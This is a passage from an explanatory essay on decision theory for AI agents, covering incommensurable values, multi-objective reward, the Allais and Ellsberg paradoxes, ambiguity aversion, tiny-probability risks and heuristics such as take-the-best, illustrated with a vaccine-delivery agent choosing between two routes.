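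Walasek and Brown mention two ways a chooser can escape the theorem. One is to use more information than ranks. The other works when the options can be ordered so that each attribute's ranking rises to a single peak and then falls. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems. A designer can tell an agent how much the options differ on each attribute as well as how they rank, but the agent then needs a rate of exchange between attributes to use that information.

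An agent can also leave some pairs unranked, but Eckersley proves that leaving one comparison in a circle open is not enough. If the tenant prefers Apartment 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 but declines to compare 1 and 3, transitivity still implies that she prefers 1 to 3, even though 3 is better than 1 on most attributes. She has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open.

### What a weighted sum misses

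A designer who gives an AI agent a scalar reward has already ruled out incomparable outcomes. Abel and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis requires completeness, so a reward function can express only goals under which any two outcomes can be compared. It must rank a walk on the beach above or below breakfast, or treat them as exactly equal. Abel and colleagues don't want to abandon rewards, but they want designers to know this limit and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

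*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a more practical objection. Silver and colleagues had noted that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. The paper replies that a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises.

Suppose the truck can deliver 10 doses to a northern clinic, 10 doses to a southern one or, because the longer trip spoils some of the load, 4 doses to each. The options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the northern clinic has a weight of a and the southern one a weight of 1 − a, the totals are:

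- North only: 10a
- South only: 10 − 10a
- Both clinics: 4a + 4(1 − a) = 4

At least one of 10a and 10 − 10a is always 5 or more, so no weights select the option that serves both clinics. Yet that option is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option does at least as well on both objectives and better on one. It also does best for the worse-served clinic, which gets 4 doses instead of none.

A non-linear rule can select the third option. If the agent scores each option by the smaller of the two clinics' shares, the scores are 0, 0 and 4. This rule still gives each option a single number, so the example shows a fault in weighted sums but does not rule out a single utility.

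The designer must also decide when to apply the rule. If the agent tosses a coin to choose which clinic to serve, each clinic gets 5 doses on average, which is more than the 4 from serving both. An agent that applies the rule to averages will toss the coin, while one that applies it to each actual delivery will serve both clinics, because the coin toss always leaves one with nothing. Only the second agent satisfies the independence axiom, because the first scores each single-clinic trip at 0 but a random mixture of the two at 5.

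Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic orderings, which give one objective absolute priority and use the others only to break ties. In general, no single number can represent these orderings, and the continuity axiom excludes them.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps objectives separate for longer. The agent receives a vector, a list with one reward per objective. In the scheme that Vamplew and colleagues recommend, the agent first learns a set of policies (ways of acting) that covers all the utility functions its users might have. A utility function over the vectors then selects one policy, which the agent carries out. An overseer reviews the result and can change the utility function, the objectives or the set of policies.

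If an outbreak makes the southern clinic more important, this agent can switch to another policy it has already learned, while an agent trained on one fixed total would have to be retrained. It can also explain what it gave up and what a different trade-off would have produced. Vamplew and colleagues add that such an agent could ask someone or shut down safely when it notices that it is too unsure which trade-off people want. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

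When it chooses, the agent still uses a utility function, which gives every policy one number. The method lets people see and revise the rate of exchange, but it doesn't help an owner who thinks no rate is correct.

### Hard choices for optimisers

Goodman draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's view. He argues that AI cannot resolve choices between options that are on a par, because machine learning trains a system to raise or lower a single number, and no such number can represent those options. His example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and should treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three conditions behind them generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman thinks that some of the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

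The conflict between the conditions doesn't establish that. It shows that designers must give something up, but one sacrifice might be clearly worse than another.

Wang locates the difficulty more precisely. An agent with several objectives typically relies on multi-objective optimisation, which takes two basic forms. Scalarisation combines the objectives into a single score. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, adds up weighted penalties for danger, discomfort, delay and energy use, and picks the path with the lowest total. Pareto optimisation discards an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Bertsimas and colleagues used this method to study how to allocate donated livers. They simulated hundreds of policies, compared them on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among those that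 remained.

Neither scalarisation nor Pareto optimisation can detect incommensurable options, a limitation that Wang calls the identification problem. Scalarisation assumes completeness, so every comparison ends in a winner or a tie. Pareto optimisation leaves many options unranked, including some that are easy to choose between. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, because each is better on one objective. The two fruit bundles are also both Pareto optimal, whether the shopper values them equally or cannot rank them.

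An agent's hesitation is no better a guide. Engineers can measure it by how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over the available actions, but an even split may mean that the options are equally good, that the agent lacks information, or that the choice is hard.

Wang expects three failures to follow, the most important of which is blockage. Designers who want an agent to respect both efficiency and fairness have to give each value an exact weight, even if every expert in ethics is certain that no exact weights are correct. This blocks many pluralist approaches to aligning AI with human values, but not purely utilitarian ones, which have only one value to maximise.

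Another problem is that human choices, which engineers often use to train agents, are an unreliable guide to preferences. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, have picked it arbitrarily, or have started with no preference and formed one by thinking it over. The record is the same in each case, so the agent cannot learn from it which explanation is correct. Goodman makes a similar objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines infer people's reward functions from their behaviour. If Chang is right, people may not have a preference to infer until they choose.

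The remaining failure is untrustworthiness. If Sartre's student had decided easily, people would suspect something was wrong with him, and Wang thinks they may feel the same about an agent that never finds a choice hard. This is the weakest of the three, since it concerns how people feel about an agent rather than what the agent does.

Wang doesn't want agents to hand every hard choice to a person. A self-driving car that did so would be dangerous. Older software has made decisions for people for years without recognising hard choices, but failing to recognise them matters more for AI agents because they do more general work with less supervision.

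### An ensemble of weights

Wang's proposed remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that each use slightly different weights. It builds on an idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who treat two options as incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Each reward model represents one permissible way of weighing the objectives, and the agent prefers one option to another only if every model scores it higher.

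Suppose the owner of the delivery agent considers any w from 200 to 350 reasonable, and the jury has four members:

| Situation | w = 200 | w = 250 | w = 300 | w = 350 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original routes | A | A | B | B | Hard choice |
| Route A costs $10 less | A | A | B | B | Hard choice |
| Route B costs $200 more | A | A | A | A | Route A |
| Chance of loss on A is 3% | B | B | B | B | Route B |

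The $10 discount doesn't settle the choice, as the small improvement test requires, but a large enough change does. The jury also avoids Arrow's problem, because a unanimity rule doesn't have to rank every pair.

Wang presents the ensemble as a concept, hasn't tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. The designer also still has to set a range for w, and the ends of that range affect what the agent does. If the owner had considered only values from 200 to 250 reasonable, the agent would have taken Route A without finding the choice hard. Agreeing on a range is still easier than agreeing on a single value.

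The ensemble's members would disagree in exactly the same way if a correct w existed and the owner didn't know it, so their disagreement also can't be used to distinguish incommensurability from ignorance. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, an established method for uncertain weights, partly because robust optimisation assumes that a correct set of weights exists, but this is a difference in how the designer interprets the disagreement.

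### Resolving a hard choice

Once an agent has identified a hard choice, it can ask a person, pick at random or try to resolve it. In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice when it starts with no preference and forms one by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. People do this by reconsidering their aims and priorities. If Sartre's student deliberates and decides to fight, he partly remakes himself, which he wouldn't do by tossing a coin.

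Wang calls AI agents' inability to do this the resolution problem. Some systems can adjust their own reward models, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent revise its objectives as people do, but presents this as expert judgement, not proof. The argument also assumes that the ignorance view is wrong. If the student learns through deliberation which option was better all along, an AI agent might learn the same thing without changing its objectives.

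Wang is undecided about whether anyone should build agents that can resolve hard choices. An agent that can revise its objectives may adopt ones its owners reject, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. People may also want to keep some value trade-offs for themselves. But some choices may arise too quickly for a person to decide and be too important to settle by coin toss. Picking at random also weakens any claim that the agent is accountable for its actions, although Wang notes that most philosophers doubt AI agents can be accountable at all.

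### Language models and agents that do not optimise

Wang says at one point that all current AI agents face both problems, but the argument about identification applies only to agents "designed as optimisers". It may not apply to large language models, on which many general-purpose agents now run, since a chatbot can say that the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona is hard and explain why.

Wang argues that a language model predicts text and plays the part of a decision-maker, without weighing objectives of its own. Its developers balance goals such as accuracy and safety, but they settle those trade-offs during training, using a scalar reward. Even if a model's behaviour counts as choosing, Wang finds no study showing that a model can identify incommensurable options. Studies that use methods from economics assume that the model either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between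 them. Studies of dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, which arise whenever each option is better on some principle.

This shows a gap in the research, not an inability. Researchers could give a language model the small improvement test by making one option slightly better and seeing whether its choices shift. Unchanged choices could reflect ignorance rather than incommensurability, but that is also true when people take the test.

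Wang accepts that developers could in theory train a model to predict which choices people find hard, but argues that good training data would be scarce because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. The apartment experiments are evidence against part of this argument, since Walasek and Brown conclude that participants had little trouble telling "cannot compare" from indifference. People may find it harder to tell incommensurability from uncertainty.

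The identification problem is a limit of a common agent design, and other designs avoid it. Eckersley proposes giving AI systems a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than, worse than, equal to or incommensurate with another. Such an agent can identify a hard choice if its designers have left the right comparisons open. Wang's ensemble is one way to produce a partial order.

The agent must still decide what to do. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random, searching harder for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good or, for very capable agents, doing research to break the tie. Eckersley considers none of these ideal. For the delivery agent, doing nothing would spoil the vaccines, and a person may not answer in time. A search might find a flight that is faster, cheaper and safer than either road, which would be the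 best choice whatever the value of w.

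## The case that uncertainty resists reduction

Suppose the owner, the clinic and everyone else agree that w is 200. Some critics still object to simply multiplying w by the chance of losing the load, even when the delivery agent knows that chance exactly. Others point out that the agent rarely knows the chance, or that the worst outcome may be one nobody thought to list.

### Allais's gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way expected utility theory forbids. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, lets a random number from 1 to 100 decide the outcome:

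| | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Thoma and Weisberg (2017) note in *Risk writ large* that most people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and that many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. They won't risk a certain million for a 10% chance of five million, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, an extra 1% risk of getting nothing seems worth taking.

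No set of utilities fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, while preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that it is less.

The two preferences together violate the independence axiom. Within each pair, the gambles pay the same if the number is 12 or higher, so under the axiom those numbers should not affect the agent's choice. The first two columns are identical in both pairs, so the agent should make the same choice in each.

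Defenders of the axiom have two answers. One is that the usual preferences are a mistake that people would correct if they saw the table. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when he met Allais in Paris, and revised them once he learned they were inconsistent. The other is that the table leaves something out. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than winning nothing when that was likely all along. If so, the two $0 entries are different outcomes with different utilities, and the preferences are consistent. This answer depends on someone having the feeling, and a delivery agent would need a reason to count the clinic's disappointment as well as its lost vaccines.

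### Caring about the spread of outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects both answers, according to a review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She thinks the preferences are reasonable and the theory should change. Two gambles with the same average can have different worst outcomes and different spreads, and an agent that gets only one outcome may care about those differences.

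Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes:

value = worst outcome + r(p) × improvement

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. On Route A, the worst outcome is −203 and there is a 0.98 chance of doing 200 points better, which gives −7 as before. In Buchak's usual example, a risk-averse agent squares the probability. The weight on the improvement then falls to 0.9604 and Route A scores −10.9, while Route B scores −8.4. Such an agent therefore takes Route B while accepting both the w of 200 and the 2%.

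Squaring also reproduces Allais's pattern. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, Gamble 1 scores 1 and Gamble 2 scores 0.9901, while Gamble 4 scores 0.02 and Gamble 3 scores 0.0121. The utilities already reflect that the fifth million matters less than the first, so the risk function represents a further kind of caution.

Thoma and Weisberg object that the theory's advice depends on how far into the future the agent describes outcomes. Suppose the truck makes 200 trips a year and losses on different trips are independent. The squaring agent prefers Route B when it evaluates each trip separately. But if it treats the whole year as one gamble, it prefers Route A, which scores about −1,620 against about −1,673 for Route B. Good and bad trips partly offset each other over a year, so the spread matters less. Expected utility favors Route A either way, by −7 to −8.2 for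 a trip and −1,400 to −1,640 for the year.

The same difficulty affects the case that motivated the theory. Someone who is certain to win a million dollars may still not have a good life, since they could fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg represent this by giving each prize a bell curve of possible lives around its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They call this value charitably small, because it makes a million dollars worth as much as five standard deviations of luck. The squaring rule now ranks Gamble 2 above Gamble 1, by 0.900 to 0.887, and still ranks Gamble 4 above Gamble 3, as expected utility theory does with the same utilities. Raising the probabilities to other powers didn't restore Allais's pattern. A smaller standard deviation did, but only by making it almost certain that bad luck wouldn't cancel out the million.

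One could reply that agents may choose their own horizon and treat whatever lies beyond it as settled, as people do when they think of the million as certain. But someone would have to decide whether the delivery agent's horizon is a trip or a year, and that decision would determine the route.

### Accepting a likely loss

Joe Carlsmith defends the opposite attitude in *On expected utility, part 2*. He compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If every life counts equally, the gamble saves ten lives on average, and Carlsmith would take it despite the 99% chance that it saves nobody. An agent that squares probabilities values the gamble at a tenth of a life, so it chooses to save the one life.

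Carlsmith's first argument treats a small probability as a series of larger ones. It assumes that, for any number of lives, you are indifferent between saving them for certain and a coin toss that saves twice as many or none. After seven tosses, you are indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. The original gamble offers a better chance of saving more people, so you should prefer it to saving one life for certain. A risk-averse agent can reject this assumption. For example, one that squares probabilities would demand four times as many lives on each toss.

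Another argument uses an urn of 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. It shouldn't matter whether a person's rescue depends on ball 1 or ball 2, since they are equally likely to be drawn. If you move people one at a time until each ball saves ten, you are certain to save ten people, which is clearly better than saving one. But an agent that cares about spread thinks each move improves the gamble, so the argument doesn't show that the original gamble was good.

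The third argument is harder to reject. If 1,000 people are drowning and the certain option saves one of them at random, it gives each person a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each a 1% chance, so all of them would want you to gamble. They would want this even if they were as risk-averse as Buchak allows, because each would be comparing a smaller chance of living with a larger one. Someone who still prefers the certain rescue has to say that avoiding a 99% chance of saving no one matters more than what every person at risk would choose.

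Carlsmith admits that lives and urns are the easy case, because they have natural units and known probabilities. One reader of the essay replied that in a real emergency they might save the one person, because they would doubt that the chance of saving the thousand was 1%.

### When nobody knows the probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable uncertainty, which he called risk, from unmeasurable uncertainty, to which he thought numerical probabilities did not apply. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) lists the situations Knight had in mind: the agent doesn't know the relevant frequencies, can't calculate the odds, or faces a unique event or a once-and-for-all decision. A first delivery down a newly opened road would be an example.

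The standard objection, which goes back to Ramsey, is that people bet on such events anyway, and their bets reveal how likely they think the events are. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a gardener who must decide whether to go for a walk or stay home to keep deer from eating the garden. If losing the garden would be as bad as missing ten walks, going out amounts to treating the chance that deer will eat it as below 10%, even if the gardener refuses to estimate that chance.

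Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example shows how this inference can fail. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player bets on the color of one ball drawn at random and wins $100 if the bet is right.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

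Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. In each case people chose the bet whose odds they knew, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, his theory's counterpart to independence. Under this principle, a choice between two bets should not depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same. Both bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so changing that payoff from $0 to $100 should not change the preference. Ellsberg wanted to know what people would do after careful thought, so he tried his examples on leading decision theorists. Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, while Howard Raiffa was tempted to break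 them and felt guilty about it. Savage, who had corrected his answers to Allais, broke the axioms and was still doing so when Ellsberg last asked.

Raiffa replied by adding a coin toss. In the first plan, heads gives you the bet on red and tails the bet on "black or yellow". In the second, heads gives you the bet on black and tails the bet on "red or yellow". Someone with the usual preferences prefers the first plan's bet whichever way the coin lands, and so should prefer the first plan. Yet both plans have a 50% chance of winning, whatever the colour of the ball. Ellsberg answered that the coin had changed the problem. His critics can fairly ask why a coin should change it, but the step from preferring each bet to preferring the whole plan relies on the same kind of principle that Ellsberg's subjects reject.

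Carlsmith's claim about the gardener is that choices imply probabilities for anyone who wants to be consistent with expected utility theory. The claim therefore does not cover people who keep their Ellsberg choices after reflection, because they do not want that consistency.

### Choosing by the worst expected utility

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published a rule that fits the usual choices. The agent has a set of probabilities it takes seriously, instead of one probability for each event. It calculates an option's expected utility under each one and judges the option by the lowest result. In the urn, the chance of winning on red is always one third, but on black it could be zero. The chance of winning on "black or yellow" is always two thirds, but on "red or yellow" it could be as low as one third.

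Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the rule include completeness and transitivity, but they require independence only when the thing mixed into both options has the same value in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A mixture can be better because it hedges against the agent's ignorance. In the urn example, a bet on black or a bet on yellow might have no chance of winning, but tossing a coin to choose between them wins exactly one third of the time.

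Now suppose that the road on Route A is new and the delivery agent knows only that the chance of losing the load is between 1% and 6%. With w at 200, Route A scores −5 at 1% and −15 at 6%. Route B, whose 0.1% chance is well established, scores −8.2. Under the rule, the agent compares −15 with −8.2 and picks Route B. The rule doesn't always favour the more familiar option. If the top of the range for Route A were 2.5%, Route A would score −8 at worst and the agent would take it.

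The obvious objection is that the rule is too cautious. Only the top of the range, 6%, affects the choice, so evidence that the true figure is probably near 1% makes no difference unless it lowers the top. A single pessimistic expert who stretched the range to 20% would lower Route A's score to −43.

Defenders of the rule reply that the set need not include every imaginable probability. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the agent's own preferences determine the set, so a less cautious agent has a smaller one. But this doesn't help a designer choose between 6% and 20%. In 1961, Ellsberg proposed a compromise that also takes the agent's best estimate into account. If that estimate is 2%, Route A's score is a weighted average of −7 and −15. The more the agent trusts its estimate, the greater the weight on −7. The agent takes Route A only if the weight on −7 is above 0.85. Ellsberg described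 people who choose this way as acting conservatively "without actually expecting the worst". He also found a minority who preferred the unknown odds, which the worst-case rule cannot represent.

Defenders of expected utility would average over the range. If every value from 1% to 6% is equally likely, the average is 3.5%, Route A scores −10, and expected utility also recommends Route B. The two methods disagree only when the average is below the break-even point of 2.6% and the top of the range is above it. Critics may object that an average treats a well-tested 2% and a guessed 2% alike. Defenders can answer that the difference affects whether to gather more evidence and how much a single new report should change the estimate, but not a choice the agent has to make now.

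Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information. Suppose an agent that follows the worst-case rule is about to choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and someone offers to tell it first whether the ball is yellow. Without the information, it would pick "black or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance of winning. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it picks red, which has at least a one-third chance, over black, which may have none. If the ball is yellow, it wins either way. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing "red or yellow", which could win as little as one third of the time, so under the worst-case rule the agent should refuse the information even though it is free and accurate.

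The agent could avoid this by committing to "black or yellow" in advance, but it would then have to keep to the plan after learning something that made it prefer red. For an AI agent that is supposed to learn as it works, this is a more serious objection than excessive caution, which can be reduced by narrowing the range.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

The worst-case rule still requires a list of what might happen. Savage accepted that such lists have limits, which is why he restricted his theory to small worlds. His son quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) as saying that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by looking ahead to every possibility. Computers have since become better at chess than any human by estimating how good positions are instead of planning for all of them. A defender of expected utility can take this as evidence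 that approximations are good enough, but planning a picnic, unlike chess, has no fixed rules.

Binmore explains why the restriction mattered so much to Savage. The axioms require an agent's judgements to be consistent with each other but not accurate. Savage thought an agent should start with its gut feelings, work out what it would believe after each piece of information it might receive, and revise any judgements that clashed, much as he had done with Allais's gambles. The resulting probabilities deserve some trust. In a large world, the agent cannot do this because it cannot list everything it might learn. Binmore gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

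Bayes' rule, the usual method of updating probabilities on new evidence, doesn't cover such surprises, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which adds a new possibility while keeping the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose the delivery agent assigns 98% to a safe load and 2% to a lost one, and then realises that the clinic's fridge might be broken. If it assigns 1% to a broken fridge, the rule sets the other two at 97.02% and 1.98%, but doesn't determine the 1%.

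It is also unclear whether the ratios should always stay the same. Binmore thinks that a real surprise can make an agent reconsider everything, and that it may then reverse its view of which of two old possibilities is more likely. If the fridge failed because of a faulty part that the truck's cold box also uses, the 2% was too low from the start.

Binmore considers expected utility theory at least as good a modelling tool as any other, and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in every situation. A defender of the theory can accept most of this and still ask what the agent should do after revising its list, when it still has to choose a road.

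### Tiny chances of vast losses

Making the list longer can also create a problem, because a very unlikely harm can decide the choice. Suppose someone points out that Route A passes through a town with a new infection, and that the driver might carry it to a city and start an epidemic. The agent puts the chance at one in a million and the harm at −10 million points, the equivalent of 50,000 lost loads. Multiplying the two gives −10, which lowers Route A's score from −7 to −17, so the agent switches to Route B.

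The decision now depends on the estimated one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic. If the chance were one in ten million, the epidemic would add only −1, and Route A would still score better, at −8 against −8.2. The owner could not use any delivery log to tell these two probabilities apart. Even showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million trips without an epidemic.

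Defenders of expected utility can say that trip records aren't the only evidence. If the driver has a one in 1,000 chance of catching the infection, and an infected driver has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic, the combined chance is one in a million, and studies of similar infections could support both numbers. The agent should also ask what equally unlikely disasters Route B might cause, since only the difference between the routes matters. These answers work well for an epidemic but less well for a made-up disaster, which anyone who wants the truck to take Route B could invent. Carlsmith distinguishes such cases, known as Pascal's mugging, from a draw from an enormous urn, where the chance is tiny but the agent knows what it is.

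Utilities with no upper or lower limit cause trouble even when the probabilities are known. For any certain benefit and any probability, however small, there is some prize so large that the agent should give up the benefit for that chance at the prize. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Carlsmith regards it as a red flag for expected utility theory with unbounded utilities, and it is one reason he is interested in utilities that have a limit. If the owner's scale stopped at −100,000, a one-in-a-million disaster could lower expected utility by at most 0.1, and the agent would stay on Route A. However, the agent would also have to treat disasters near the limit as almost equally bad, even if one kills ten times as many people as another.

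Ignoring every probability below some threshold would also keep the agent on Route A, but it would violate continuity and make the result depend on how the agent divides up its work. A truck that makes the trip 200 times a year for 50 years takes a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times, which adds up to a chance of about 1%. An agent that applies the threshold to each trip would ignore the risk every time.

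## The case for rules of thumb

All the methods so far require the agent to calculate something, whether an expected utility, a worst case or an average of the two. People usually defend rules of thumb as approximations that avoid most of this calculation. Some psychologists go further and hold that a rule that ignores information can give better answers than a model that uses all of it.

### The cost of calculating

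Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning that they look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. As *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes it, a person who satisfices sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets that level.

The owner of the delivery agent could ask for any route that takes under six hours, costs under $400 and has less than a 1% chance of losing the load. The agent would reject Route A and accept Route B without needing a value for w. The three limits still reflect a judgment about what matters, and they can produce the same reversals as the 1% limit did in the example where a doctor could have flown to the clinic. The agent would also miss any better route it hadn't checked before it stopped searching.

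Simon argued for satisficing partly because the best option, like the best move in chess, is often impossible to calculate. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a related idea into a theory called resource rationality. Under this theory, the best way to decide is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to the time and energy spent thinking. With w at 200, the two routes differ by 1.2 points, and an hour's delay loses 1 point. Holding the truck at the depot for two hours of analysis therefore loses more than taking the worse route. With w at 5,000, the routes differ by 90 points, so the analysis is worth the two-hour delay.

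The agent can't know that the difference is only 1.2 points until it has done the analysis, and deciding how long to think also requires a calculation. A designer can avoid this problem by doing the calculation once for a class of deliveries and giving the agent the resulting rule. But on this theory the rule is still second best, because the agent would use the full model if computing took no time or resources.

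Gigerenzer and Brighton deny that this trade-off between accuracy and effort holds in general. Their simplest example of a good rule is the gaze heuristic, which baseball players use to catch a ball that is already high in the air. The player watches the ball and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. He ends up where the ball lands without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that such a player behaves "as if" he had solved a set of differential equations, but a robot can follow the rule without solving them.

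### Bias, variance and noise

The gaze heuristic is quick, but it doesn't show that ignoring information can improve a prediction. That argument comes from statistics. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, explain it with a model that predicts how many miles a car will last. The make and design of the car belong in the model. Adding the driver's weight looks harmless, but it tends to make predictions about new cars worse, because the model starts to fit coincidences among the cars it has already seen. Statisticians call this overfitting. It follows from a formula for the average squared error of a model's predictions:

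expected prediction error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

The irreducible error is noise that no model can remove. Bias is the amount by which a model's predictions are too high or too low on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if someone fitted the model to a different sample. Making a model more complex usually reduces its bias and increases its variance.

Suppose the delivery agent needs to estimate the chance of losing a load on a road where the true chance is 3%. The agent knows from many thousands of trips that the average across all roads is 2%. It can use that average for every road, or use the share of loads lost on this road alone. The table gives the errors for both methods in squared percentage points, leaving out the noise, which is the same for both.

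| | 2% for every road | This road's last 50 trips | This road's last 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | About 0 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

The fixed 2% is always wrong by one percentage point, but it is a better estimate than the loss rate measured on this road until the agent has data from about 291 trips there. With only 50 trips, one more or one fewer lost load changes the measured rate by two percentage points.

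A Bayesian statistician would combine the two sources, giving 15% of the weight to the road's 50 trips and 85% to the overall average. This reduces the error to 0.85, which is lower than either method achieves alone. But to choose those weights, the agent also has to estimate how much a road is likely to differ from the average.

A smaller error also doesn't guarantee a better choice. With w at 200, the agent should take Route B if the chance of loss on Route A is above 2.6%. A fixed 2% is a better estimate than one based on 50 trips whether the true chance is 3% or 1%, but it leads to better decisions only at 1%. If the true chance is 3%, an agent that assumes 2% always takes the wrong route, while one that relies on the 50 trips takes the right route about 44% of the time. If the true chance is 1%, the agent that assumes 2% always takes the right route, while the one that relies on the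 trips takes the wrong route about 9% of the time.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a heuristic in 1996 that takes ignoring information much further. Take-the-best predicts which of two things ranks higher on some measure, and it decides on the basis of a single yes-or-no cue. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, give the steps:

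1. Look up the cue with the highest validity. A cue's validity is the share of correct predictions it gives among the pairs it can tell apart.
2. If one option has a 1 on this cue and the other doesn't, stop. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if there are none left.
3. Predict that the option with the 1 ranks higher.

They illustrate it with homelessness in American cities. A 1 means the cue points to a higher rate, and the cues are listed from most to least valid.

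| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

To compare Los Angeles with Chicago, the heuristic needs only rent control, and it correctly picks Los Angeles. Chicago and New Orleans tie on rent control, so it uses vacant homes and correctly picks Chicago. Los Angeles and New York tie until the last cue. The heuristic gets New York and Chicago wrong because only New York has rent control. It is right on five of the six pairs after looking up an average of two cues. Tallying, which counts each city's 1s, uses all six cues and makes the same six predictions.

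Four cities are too few to show how well a method works. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a larger test on 20 data sets, on topics including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each data set had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. They compared take-the-best with tallying and with multiple regression, the standard statistical method, which estimates a separate weight for every cue. They fitted each method to half the objects and tested it on the other half.

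Regression was the most accurate on the half it had been fitted to. On the other half, take-the-best was the most accurate on average and regression did worse than tallying. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per prediction, against 7.7 for the other two. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would be the most accurate. Without testing rules of this kind, Keeney and Raiffa had written that they "will rarely pass a test of reasonableness".

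In a task about the populations of 83 German cities, researchers found the best possible order of nine cues for half of the cities and tested it on the other half. There, it predicted less accurately than ordering by validity, which ignores any overlap between the cues.

A Bayesian network was a stronger competitor than regression. On the same 20 problems, it estimated how the cues depend on each other and predicted better than take-the-best, by up to three percentage points on average. It needed days of computing time, which was a serious drawback in 1999 but matters much less now. In the homelessness data, the researchers had also turned five of the six measurements into yes-or-no cues, discarding detail that a more complex method might have used.

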